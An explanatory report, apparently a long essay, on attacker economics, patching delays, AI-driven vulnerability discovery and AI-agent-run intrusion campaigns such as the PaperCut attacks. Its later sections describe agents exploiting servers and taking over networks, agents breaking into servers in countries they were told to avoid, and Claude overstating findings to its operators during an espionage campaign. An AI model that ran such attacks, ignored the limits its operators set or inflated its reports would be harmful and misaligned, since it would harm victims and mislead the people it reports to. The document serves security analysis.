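Herley's model also implies that giving attackers more false leads is a defense. In one of his examples, when the proportion of profitable people falls from 10% to 1%, the number worth attacking falls 24-fold, because the attacker has to be much more selective. Volunteers already waste scammers' time by pretending to believe them. In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice that keeps telephone scammers talking. This works less well if the scammer also uses a machine to talk.

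### The vulnerabilities that attackers ignore

Attackers also choose among vulnerabilities. Software makers and researchers published about 48,000 in 2025, including about 4,000 rated "critical". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, equivalent to 0.5% of the total and 6% of the number rated critical. These percentages are rough comparisons, because some of the 240 were published in earlier years and some had lower ratings.

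Undetected attacks explain part of the gap. CISA adds a vulnerability to the list only when it has evidence that someone has exploited it, and a spy who uses one against three embassies may leave no evidence. But even if the list included only one in five exploited vulnerabilities, the true number would be about 1,200, less than a third of the number rated critical.

Many other vulnerabilities are of little use to a criminal. A severity rating describes how much damage a flaw could do on a machine that has it, but the software may run on only a few hundred machines, none reachable from the internet. An attacker who can already break into a popular brand of firewall also gains little from a second way into the same companies.

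A shortage of skilled labor is probably another major reason attackers leave flaws unused. Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for Windows flaws that Microsoft had not expected attackers to use, which suggests that attackers ignore many usable flaws because writing an exploit takes weeks. If so, AI could help attackers exploit more flaws even if nobody finds new ones.

Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) counts 36,962 vulnerabilities published in the third quarter of 2026, about three times the 2025 quarterly average. If the number of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't rise nearly as much, a shortage of vulnerabilities was not holding attackers back.

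### Ready-made access

Criminals avoid having to choose victims in advance by infecting as many computers as they can and picking out the valuable victims afterward. They use an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login cookies (files that keep a user signed in). The stolen data also shows which sites each person uses, so a criminal can search it for employees of large companies.

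Specialists called initial access brokers test such logins and sell the ones that give access to a company's network. In recent years, the data from one infected computer has typically sold for around $10, while access to a company has cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. In the example above, an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time at $500 an attempt spends an average of $10,000 per break-in. Buying access for $1,000 would save $9,000.

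Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains that ransomware gangs can then concentrate on taking over the network and extorting the owner. For half of the ransomware victims whose logins had leaked before the attack, the leak occurred within the preceding 95 days. This timing is consistent with a quick sale, but it doesn't prove that the gang used those logins.

A stolen bank login yields less money than the account balance suggests. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief also needs people willing to pass the money on before the bank notices. Herley says that sellers of stolen bank logins asked for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

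Verizon's annual study of data breaches (2026) found that 31% started with the exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploitation passed stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years. Stolen or misused logins fell from 22% to 13%. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part of that fall to a change of method, since Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust.

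The 13% covers only the first step of a breach. Passwork, which sells password managers, points out that attackers misused logins at some stage in 39% of breaches. An intruder who gets in through a faulty firewall often then uses an employee's password to go further.

Verizon's breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before the recent jump in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. Later counts from other companies disagree about the most common way in:

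- Palmer (2026), in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*, reports that phishing came first in the cases that Cisco's Talos group investigated.
- Palmer (2026), in *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware*, reports that phishing, password guessing and other attacks on logins had overtaken software vulnerabilities in the ransomware cases Sophos studied.
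- Beazley Security found that exploitation of internet-facing services doubled from 14% to 28% of ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026, among those where it could identify the way in.

Each company sees mainly its own customers, so none of these counts covers all attacks. They do show that attackers have several ways in, and an organization that closes one may face attempts through another.

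### Deception wears out with use

Spies and saboteurs care less about profit than criminals do, but their operations may be hard to multiply for another reason. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that cyber operations depend on deception. The intruder has to pass for a legitimate user, and the victim can often end the operation by noticing it, so intruders have a reason to hold back. Defenders can also deceive intruders, for example by planting fake files and decoy machines.

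Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that an attacker usually has to trade off speed, the size of the effect, and control over it. His main evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours, after at least six months of preparation. In 2017, the NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage, but it spread far beyond Ukraine, even to companies in Russia.

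More computing power lets an attacker reach more victims, but each additional victim makes exposure more likely. Suppose each victim has a 1% chance of discovering the operation and publishing a sample of the attacker's program. The operation then stays secret about 90% of the time with 10 victims, but less than 1% of the time with 500.

An AI agent could give each victim a different program and a different cover story, so discovering one attack would reveal less about the others. But AI models have improved little at evading detection, on the only available measure. Secrecy also matters less to a ransomware gang, because it only has to stay hidden until it has encrypted the files, after which it announces itself.

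### AI-written phishing and the smallest targets

Personalized phishing used to need a person to research each victim and write the message. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues had language models do both and sent the messages to volunteers. About 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts. Generic phishing messages got 12%. The experiment had only 101 participants, and it is easier to get someone to click a link than to make a payment. Still, the result suggests that models can do the research and writing that previously kept targeted phishing from becoming a mass attack.

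Personalization is still worthwhile only for frauds that earn much more per victim than Storm earned per drug customer. If personalization had multiplied Storm's drug orders by 4.5, the extra orders would have brought in less than 0.003 cents per message. Having a model read 5,000 tokens about each person would cost about 18 times that, assuming a price of ten cents per million tokens.

Criminals have adopted AI mainly for familiar methods. According to SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen logins, 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking into systems in Verizon's data were related to phishing. Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) concludes from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft data that AI was speeding up phishing, malware and ransomware without changing the main causes of breaches. In October 2026 Rapid7, a security company,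 reported that people still directed most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology was improving.

AI can also help judge what a victim is worth. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool in a campaign to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The model analyzed stolen financial records to help set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Most of the victims were substantial organizations, so the case shows AI doing an analyst's work but doesn't show attackers moving to smaller targets.

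Break-ins are becoming cheap enough to make smaller targets profitable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. If 5% of such attempts succeeded against real companies, a victim would have to be worth about $3,400 for the attacker to break even, compared with $10,000 at $500 an attempt. At $168 an attempt, the dental practice in the table would be worth attacking, but the household would not. The cost per attempt would have to fall another 34-fold to reach $5.

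That network had no defenders, but many small firms have nobody watching for intruders either. They also tend to use different combinations of software, which used to help protect them. In one of Herley's examples, dividing the same victims into 20 groups that each require a different attack reduces the share worth attacking from 34% to 2%. Such differences are much less of an obstacle to an agent that can adapt to each network.

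Beazley Security recorded 38% more ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. That doesn't show that AI caused the rise or that gangs have moved to smaller victims. So far, the argument that small targets are losing their protection is based more on falling costs than on data about who has been attacked.

Small victims also have to be able to pay. A gang that extorts a thousand dental practices has to negotiate with each one, and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data refused to pay. Even if a language model handles the negotiations, a practice with good backups has little reason to pay $6,000.

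## Patching: the race between a fix and its exploit

A small firm that is cheap to attack can still be safe if its software has no vulnerability that the attacker can use. Fixing a vulnerability takes a series of people who mostly don't know each other. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the usual order. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it to the software's maker. The maker checks whether it is real and how urgent it is (triage), writes a fix, tests that the fix doesn't break anything else, and releases the patch with a public notice. Finally, every owner of an affected machine has to read the notice, find the machine and install the patch.

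A machine's exposure is the time from the first working exploit to the installation of the fix on that machine. If attackers have an exploit on day *E* and the owner installs the patch on day *I*, exposure is

*I* − *E*

days, or zero if the owner was faster. Suppose a maker releases a patch on day 0, attackers have an exploit on day 30, and a company installs the patch on day 43. The company is exposed for 13 days. If attackers need only one day, its exposure rises to 42 days, although it works exactly as fast as before. To get back to 13 days, it would have to install the patch on day 14.

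### What the worms left behind

Almost none of this chain existed on November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that copied itself from one Unix computer to the next. It got in by exploiting a programming error in a service that looked up users, by using a debugging feature in the mail program, and by guessing passwords. It infected the same machines repeatedly, until they could do little but run copies of it. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet, was a guess.

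Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the Morris worm overnight and soon had fixes. Getting them to other sites was harder, because many had disconnected from the network or shut down their mail. A friend of Morris's posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late to help. Within weeks DARPA paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff took reports at any hour, passed them to software makers and published warnings.

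By the late 1990s there were many warnings, and each security company had its own names for the same flaws, so an administrator with two alerts could not easily tell whether they concerned one problem or two. In 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, proposed a shared list. The list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), started that September with 321 numbered entries. It gained 93,450 entries from January to early November 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

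Neither CERT nor CVE could make anyone install a patch. On January 25, 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer began spreading through Microsoft's database software. It infected at least 75,000 machines and disabled thousands of cash machines. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and its speed depended mainly on how fast its hosts' connections could send packets. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

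No administrator could have responded in ten minutes, but they had already had six months to install the patch, which Microsoft released in July 2002. Installing it meant copying files by hand, and many owners did not know they had the database, because a small version of it came inside other programs. Some of Microsoft's own machines lacked the patch.

Slammer was typical in coming after its fix. The table gives approximate gaps for well-known worms that attacked Microsoft software.

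| Worm | Fix released | Worm appeared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 2001 | July 2001 | 25 days |
| Slammer | July 2002 | January 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | July 2003 | August 2003 | 26 days |
| Sasser | April 2004 | April 2004 | 17 days |
| Conficker | October 2008 | November 2008 | 29 days |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | May 2017 | 59 days |

In January 2002, before Slammer, Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. For about two months that spring, the company stopped writing new Windows code while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the existing code for flaws, at a cost of about $100 million. Microsoft was then finishing Windows Server 2003. By its own count, it issued 24 serious security bulletins in that system's first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000.

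Software companies also changed how patches were installed. From October 2003, Microsoft released most patches on a fixed Tuesday each month so that companies could plan for them. A large update to Windows XP in August 2004 enabled a firewall by default and prompted users to turn on automatic updates. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, updated itself without requiring the user's approval.

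Fast worms became rare after 2004, even though attackers' tools kept improving. Machines and connections got faster, and by 2013 anyone could scan the whole internet in under an hour with free software. The new defaults are a plausible explanation for the decline. Home routers also helped, because they blocked most uninvited connections as a side effect of letting several computers share one address. Criminals had also learned to earn money from quiet botnets, and a worm that drew public attention would hurt that business.

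In the WannaCry attack, the institutions failed at getting the patch installed. The worm used an exploit that had leaked from the NSA, which had then warned Microsoft. Murphy and Stone report that the patch came out about a month before the exploit became public and two months before the attack. WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its ransom demands brought in only about $250,000. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of victims had Windows 7, for which Microsoft was still issuing free patches. Few ran the long-abandoned Windows XP, contrary to a common belief. In many organizations, the patch was not installed because no one had given the required approval.

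### Whether finding flaws helps at all

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security consultant Eric Rescorla questioned the assumption behind all this effort, that it is good to find and report vulnerabilities. A patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who then target everyone who is slow to install it. If nobody had reported the flaw, perhaps no attacker would ever have found it.

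Let *p* be the chance that attackers would eventually find the flaw themselves. Let *Q* be the damage they would do while only they knew of it, and *D* the damage from attacks once it is public. Reporting the flaw leads to damage *D*. Leaving it alone leads to expected damage of *p*(*Q* + *D*), because the public attacks would follow the quiet ones. Reporting is better only if

*p* × (*Q* + *D*) > *D*.

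If the quiet and public attacks do equal damage, *p* has to exceed one half.

Whether *p* is that high depends partly on how many flaws the software contains. If there are only a few, attackers will probably find the same ones, and each fix leaves noticeably fewer to discover. Rescorla looked for a resulting decline in the rate of discovery in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear evidence of one. His dates came from a public database with many errors, so he did not claim to have proved that searching was useless, but he thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to spend money on it.

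Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used cleaner data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually concerned with security, back to the versions that introduced them. About 62% had been there since before the first version in the study. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time, so the supply did shrink, but slowly. Half of the old flaws survived at least 2.6 years.

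This is good evidence that searching for flaws can reduce their number in stable code. It is weaker evidence about programs that change quickly, because 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed during the study. The decline could also mean that people had stopped looking as hard.

The records of BUSBY, the private exploit group, give a rough value for *p*, since other people found and disclosed about 40% of its stockpile over 14 years. At *p* = 0.4, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if quiet attacks would do more than one and a half times as much damage as public ones. At *p* = 0.9, they would need to do only about a ninth as much. If attackers are almost certain to find the flaw anyway, Rescorla's objection no longer applies, and the remaining problem is getting the patch installed quickly.

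### How the average reached minus seven days

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the most quoted series on the speed of attackers. It measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the early figures, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the later ones.

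| Period | Average time from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available and which count as negative, with n-days, which they exploit afterward and which count as positive. Of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant analyzed for 2023, attackers first used 97 before a patch was available and 41 afterward (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). With a similar mix, an average of −7 could come from zero-days exploited 20 days before the patch and n-days exploited 23 days after it. The average can therefore fall because attackers use more zero-days, or because investigators get better at discovering them, even if nobody exploits n-days any faster.

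The average is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Mandiant excluded 15 of them from the 2023 figure, and including them would have raised the average from five days to 47. The series covers only exploited vulnerabilities, which are a small minority of those published.

The n-days alone are more informative for an owner deciding when to install a patch. CPO Magazine reported that in 2023 attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. That is faster than in earlier years, but the percentages cover only 41 vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found no consistent link between when an exploit was published and when attacks began.

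Patching is still useful after a zero-day attack, because other attackers usually exploit the same flaw later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing program, before the patches of July 2025, and three more did so afterward. Schneier (2024) notes in *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* that the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) concluded that attackers have the most success within two years of a flaw's disclosure.

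Rapid7 (2026) instead measures the interval between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. That interval can't start before publication, and it includes the time CISA takes to collect evidence. Rapid7 also found that the number of newly published serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

AI probably explains little of this, at least through 2025. Mandiant does not regard that year's breaches as the direct result of AI (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

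### Forty-three days to finish the job

Defenders got slower at patching at about the same time. In Verizon's data, the time to fix a vulnerability completely rose from 32 days to 43, while the median organization faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities, according to *Security Stagflation*, an article from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon's patching data, reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it there, a figure that has not changed (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Both numbers can be right. If a company patches nine of its ten servers in nine days and the last one in 43, its median is nine days, but an intruder can exploit the flaw on the last server for all 43.

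A third measure tracks flaws from the day CISA adds them to its list. In 2025, 35% of the affected installations were still vulnerable after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of a fix soon. This measure comes closest to measuring exposure because attackers are already using the flaws when tracking begins.

Abbasi attributes the slowdown to volume. Organizations closed more flaws than ever, but the number of installations with a listed flaw grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth could reflect a longer list and more machines under Qualys's scanners. Qualys also sells the automated patching it recommends. Still, a constant nine-day median and a growing backlog are what one would expect if a fixed number of people had more to do.

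### 37,966 findings and 629 fixes

AI models have since begun to find vulnerabilities by the thousand. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot see what Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

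Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic searches it for vulnerabilities and publishes the counts. The people who maintain open-source programs are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) provides the May figures for reports and fixes, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
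|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixes maintainers released | 97 | 629 |

A human review separates the first two rows. By November six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic calls this review the rate-limiting step. It skipped the review for 3,225 reports, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. At least 28,000 findings had been neither reviewed nor sent to anyone.

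From May to November the models produced about 91 new findings a day, while maintainers released about three fixes a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already sent. This estimate is pessimistic because some reports will need no fix and Anthropic misses fixes that maintainers don't announce. Companies patched their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could assign paid programmers and didn't have to persuade a stranger that the bug was real.

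VulnCheck's criticism of the pace of fixes is largely a misreading. It called the results a "staggering failure" and counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Those were the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals details only after a waiting period. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's own earlier review, noted that the summary page already showed 421 fixes in September. By the summary page's count, maintainers had added 208 in two months.

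VulnCheck's other objections hold up better. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that serious. The maintainers of curl, who had agreed to receive unreviewed reports from a newer Anthropic service, rejected 19 of 34, confirmed six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE entries that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic. Exploitation could be low because the flaws were unimportant or because maintainers fixed them first, and the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

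About 1,650 of the 7,349 public entries are labelled "duplicate", which gives some evidence about Rescorla's *p*. VulnCheck thinks someone else found many of these flaws while they sat in Anthropic's queue. If that is true of all of them, more than a fifth of the entries had a second finder within a year, compared with about 6% a year for BUSBY's stockpile. Some may instead be flaws that Claude reported twice, so the true rate is uncertain. But if different models do find the same flaws, a flaw waiting in a queue is no longer hidden from attackers.

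### From a patch, or a rumor, to an exploit

Attackers have long compared the old and new versions of a program to learn what a patch changed. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues automated part of this with a system that used the two versions to produce inputs that triggered the patched flaw. It worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. Turning such an input into control of a machine still took an expert, which slowed attackers down. In the exploit-writing tests of 2026, a model removed much of that delay by going from a Windows patch to full administrator rights in hours.

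Open-source projects usually develop in public, so a fix may be visible to everyone for days before users can install it. To limit the damage, projects rely on embargoes, in which the few people who know about a serious flaw stay silent until the patch is ready and the main distributors can release it together.

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that an embargo may fail even if no details leak. Knowing only roughly what a flaw was about, he used AI agents to find the exploit before the public patch came out. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" now seems to be enough. The programmer Simon Willison commented that such speed appears incompatible with the way open-source projects handle embargoes. Madhavapeddy's account is a single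 case, and he knows far more than most attackers about where to point an agent, but the agents did the part that used to take weeks.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes his remedy as writing and releasing patches faster. But a patch can give attackers a clue to the next attack. In July 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in SharePoint that it did not think anyone was exploiting. Murphy and Stone recount that days later, Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that Microsoft had not fixed.

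Installing every patch immediately is risky because a patch can itself be faulty. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2002, Steve Beattie and colleagues calculated that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release, because by then other people would have discovered whether it broke anything. But they were weighing the risk of a bad patch against attackers who needed weeks to develop an exploit. If an exploit takes a day, waiting ten days leaves a computer exposed for nine.

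### Maintainers who asked for less

The flood of bug reports hit maintainers first. By May, several had asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch. Before the good reports came, many maintainers had spent months answering worthless ones written by weaker models. The backlog led some projects, including curl, to close their bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports.

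The OpenJS Foundation, which coordinates security work for many JavaScript projects, stopped this work entirely from September 17 to October 6, 2026, after curl had taken a similar summer break. Gascón, who took part, explains in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that unpaid volunteers do most of the work and needed the rest. No emergency came up during the break. The foundation still published 34 CVE entries that September, more than in any earlier month, although it was open for only half the month.

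People who find vulnerabilities have run into the same limit. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University said his students had used OpenAI's GPT models to find about 1,000 vulnerabilities, faster than they could write them up. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) also reports that Microsoft's monthly patches covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Companies that test each patch before installing it now have several times as many to test.

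Money for more searching does little to clear the backlog of reports awaiting fixes. Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), and the US government set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate reports and fixes. Credits pay for a model's time, so they help with the backlog only if maintainers trust a model to triage the reports and write the patches.

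### Automatic repair

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how much of that work a machine can do. In the August 2025 final, seven systems working without human help found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities (54 of 70) and patched 61% (43 of 70). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists took about 45 minutes on average to write a patch. They also discovered 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11 of them.

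Once the contest systems had found a planted flaw, they repaired it about 80% of the time. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws in Anthropic's reports. These rates don't show who programs better, because a patch counted in the contest if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests. A maintainer, who will get the complaints if something breaks, also has to ask whether the patch removes the underlying cause, whether it will slow the program down, and whether users such as hospitals depend on the behavior it changes.

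Murphy and Stone argued in 2025 that faster repair would not matter much, since writing the fix was rarely what caused delays. They cited Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, which says that software makers met its 90-day deadline, sometimes with an extension, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Their argument was reasonable when a few experts sent a few reports to large companies. Glasswing has since sent thousands of reports to small projects, where writing fixes has become a bottleneck that machines could plausibly ease. That would not speed up the last step, installing the fixes.

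### Old software and few staff

Murphy and Stone worry most about that last link. They distinguish companies such as Google, which can deploy new defenses within months, from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. A UK government survey they cite found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used a second factor for logins.

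While skilled attackers were scarce, this neglect was often a reasonable risk. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it unreasonable, partly by shortening the time from notice to exploit. Firms typically raise their security budgets after an attack, so if thousands are attacked in the same year, they will all compete for the same scarce specialists.

Even a large company can fail to patch in time. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax received an urgent warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application, because the company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before anyone noticed in late July. An audit two years earlier had recommended keeping an accurate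 inventory and automating patches, but Equifax had not done so.

AI could have found that server. It can read network traffic and logs, list every program in use and match the list against new CVE entries. Murphy and Stone agree but doubt that the firms that need it most will have it soon. Unlike a code-review tool, which works much the same everywhere, an inventory tool has to fit each company's mix of systems, and somebody has to install it, pay for it and act on what it finds.

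The history of automatic updates suggests that this pessimism is overdone for small firms with no security staff. A dentist whose browser and office software update themselves gets fixes from Google's and Microsoft's engineers without hiring anyone or making any decision. If a firm moves its records to a well-run cloud service, the provider patches the server too. For these firms, being small and having no security staff matters less than it did in 2003.

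A fix to a software library doesn't protect a factory until the manufacturer of its control system includes the fix in an update. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, in 2014, the fix was simple and large websites installed it quickly. Owners of industrial controllers and network devices had to wait for each manufacturer to adopt the new version, rebuild its own software, test it and release it. Murphy and Stone say this took weeks, and that the update never came where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

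## Attacks run by AI agents: which limits fell

Fixes for PaperCut, which organizations use to track and charge for printing, went through far fewer steps to reach users than fixes for most industrial software. Its maker published a security advisory and emergency patches for two flaws on August 27, 2026, and anyone who ran a PaperCut server could install the patches directly. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. On August 31, an operator began using AI agents to attack the flaws, and two security companies saw enough to reconstruct most of what followed.

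### From an empty workspace to 440 servers

GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers that attract attackers, had been watching this operator's server since early July because of earlier attacks. The operator, who probably speaks Russian, created an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on August 31. The agents ran on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They worked out the flaws from the patch, wrote and tested an exploit, and had a list of 1,005 possible targets by 16:26. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they broke into a real server in Australia. A little over two hours later, they had an account that could administer every computer on its owner's network.

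The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents entered 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The pace then slowed, and by 23:12 they had entered just over 223 servers, an average of about one every four minutes. They reached the rest the following day, bringing the total to at least 440. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organizations that ran these servers, in 48 countries. Schools and other educational bodies ran 204 of the servers, probably because they are PaperCut's main customers.

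The Slammer worm spread even faster in 2003, but it did the same thing to every machine, and its author could not correct it after release. The PaperCut agents could correct their program between attempts. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files that the operator had left exposed on the internet, including notes recording how the agents sorted failed attempts by cause, changed their program and tried again. One such correction let them complete the attack on eight more targets.

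### Where most of the break-ins stopped

Entering a print server was only the first step, and GreyNoise counted how far the agents got.

| Stage reached | Victims | Share of those entered |
|---|---|---|
| Server entered | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials taken | 280 | 64% |
| Deeper system secrets taken | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The largest drop came at the end, where only about one in twelve of the victims that had lost deeper secrets also lost the whole network. (The true number of takeovers may be 13, because GreyNoise's timeline puts the first one in Australia but its country table lists none there.) Slowness doesn't explain the drop, because when the agents succeeded, they took over the network in between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

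Part of the explanation is that the operator didn't follow up. GreyNoise saw gaps of several days between a break-in and a takeover, and attributes them entirely to the operator's inaction. The agents were so fast that the operator had become the slowest part of the attack. The victims' defenses probably mattered too. On September 3 the operator's list still contained 398 systems for further work, so the 12 takeovers are a minimum. But Blackpoint found that the agents had already marked 367 of those systems as failed or incomplete, so most of the other networks had not simply been forgotten.

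On September 1 the operator queued 517 targets, and a summary from that day lists 291 failures. In 161 cases the attack ran but did not return the expected result, and in 56 the server rejected a change that the attack depended on. Fourteen failed for other reasons, mostly connection timeouts. In the remaining 60, the agents could run commands on the server but could not create an administrator account. GreyNoise would presumably count those 60 as break-ins. If the 291 failures and the 517 targets belong to the same run, the agents failed to break into about 45% of the targets.

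Cloudflare's web application firewall, an ordinary filter that inspects requests to a website and drops suspicious ones, blocked at least one attack run by an AI agent. One blocked attempt doesn't show how often such filters work, but stopping this one required no special defense against AI.

The operator also lost some control over the agents. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but GreyNoise's table shows they broke into 20 servers in eight of those countries. Nine were in South Africa, where the agents took over a whole network, and five were in Brazil. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep four of the eight countries out of new target lists, so somebody may have noticed. Criminals often avoid countries whose police could reach them, and for them a 5% mistake rate could be dangerous.

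### How much of the work the agents did

GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint wrote that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the agents performed most of the tasks while a person started the project, interrupted a long scan, and decided which victims to pursue and when.

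Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take.

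In one of Anthropic's examples, one to four hours of work by Claude needed two to ten minutes of human attention. In another, two to six hours needed five to twenty minutes. People therefore did about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples when measured by time, but Anthropic put their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%, so the percentage depends on what one counts. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes a similar ambiguity in the 80 to 90% figure, which Anthropic's full report applies to tactical operations and its website applies to the whole campaign.

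Claude created some of the human work itself, because it often overstated its findings and people had to check them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery.

Outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the models would do what these attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users got evasions and nonsense. Bob Rudis, a vice president at GreyNoise, thought that AI sped things up for a "TINY FRACTION" of attackers and probably lowered their labor costs, but didn't meaningfully change the threat.

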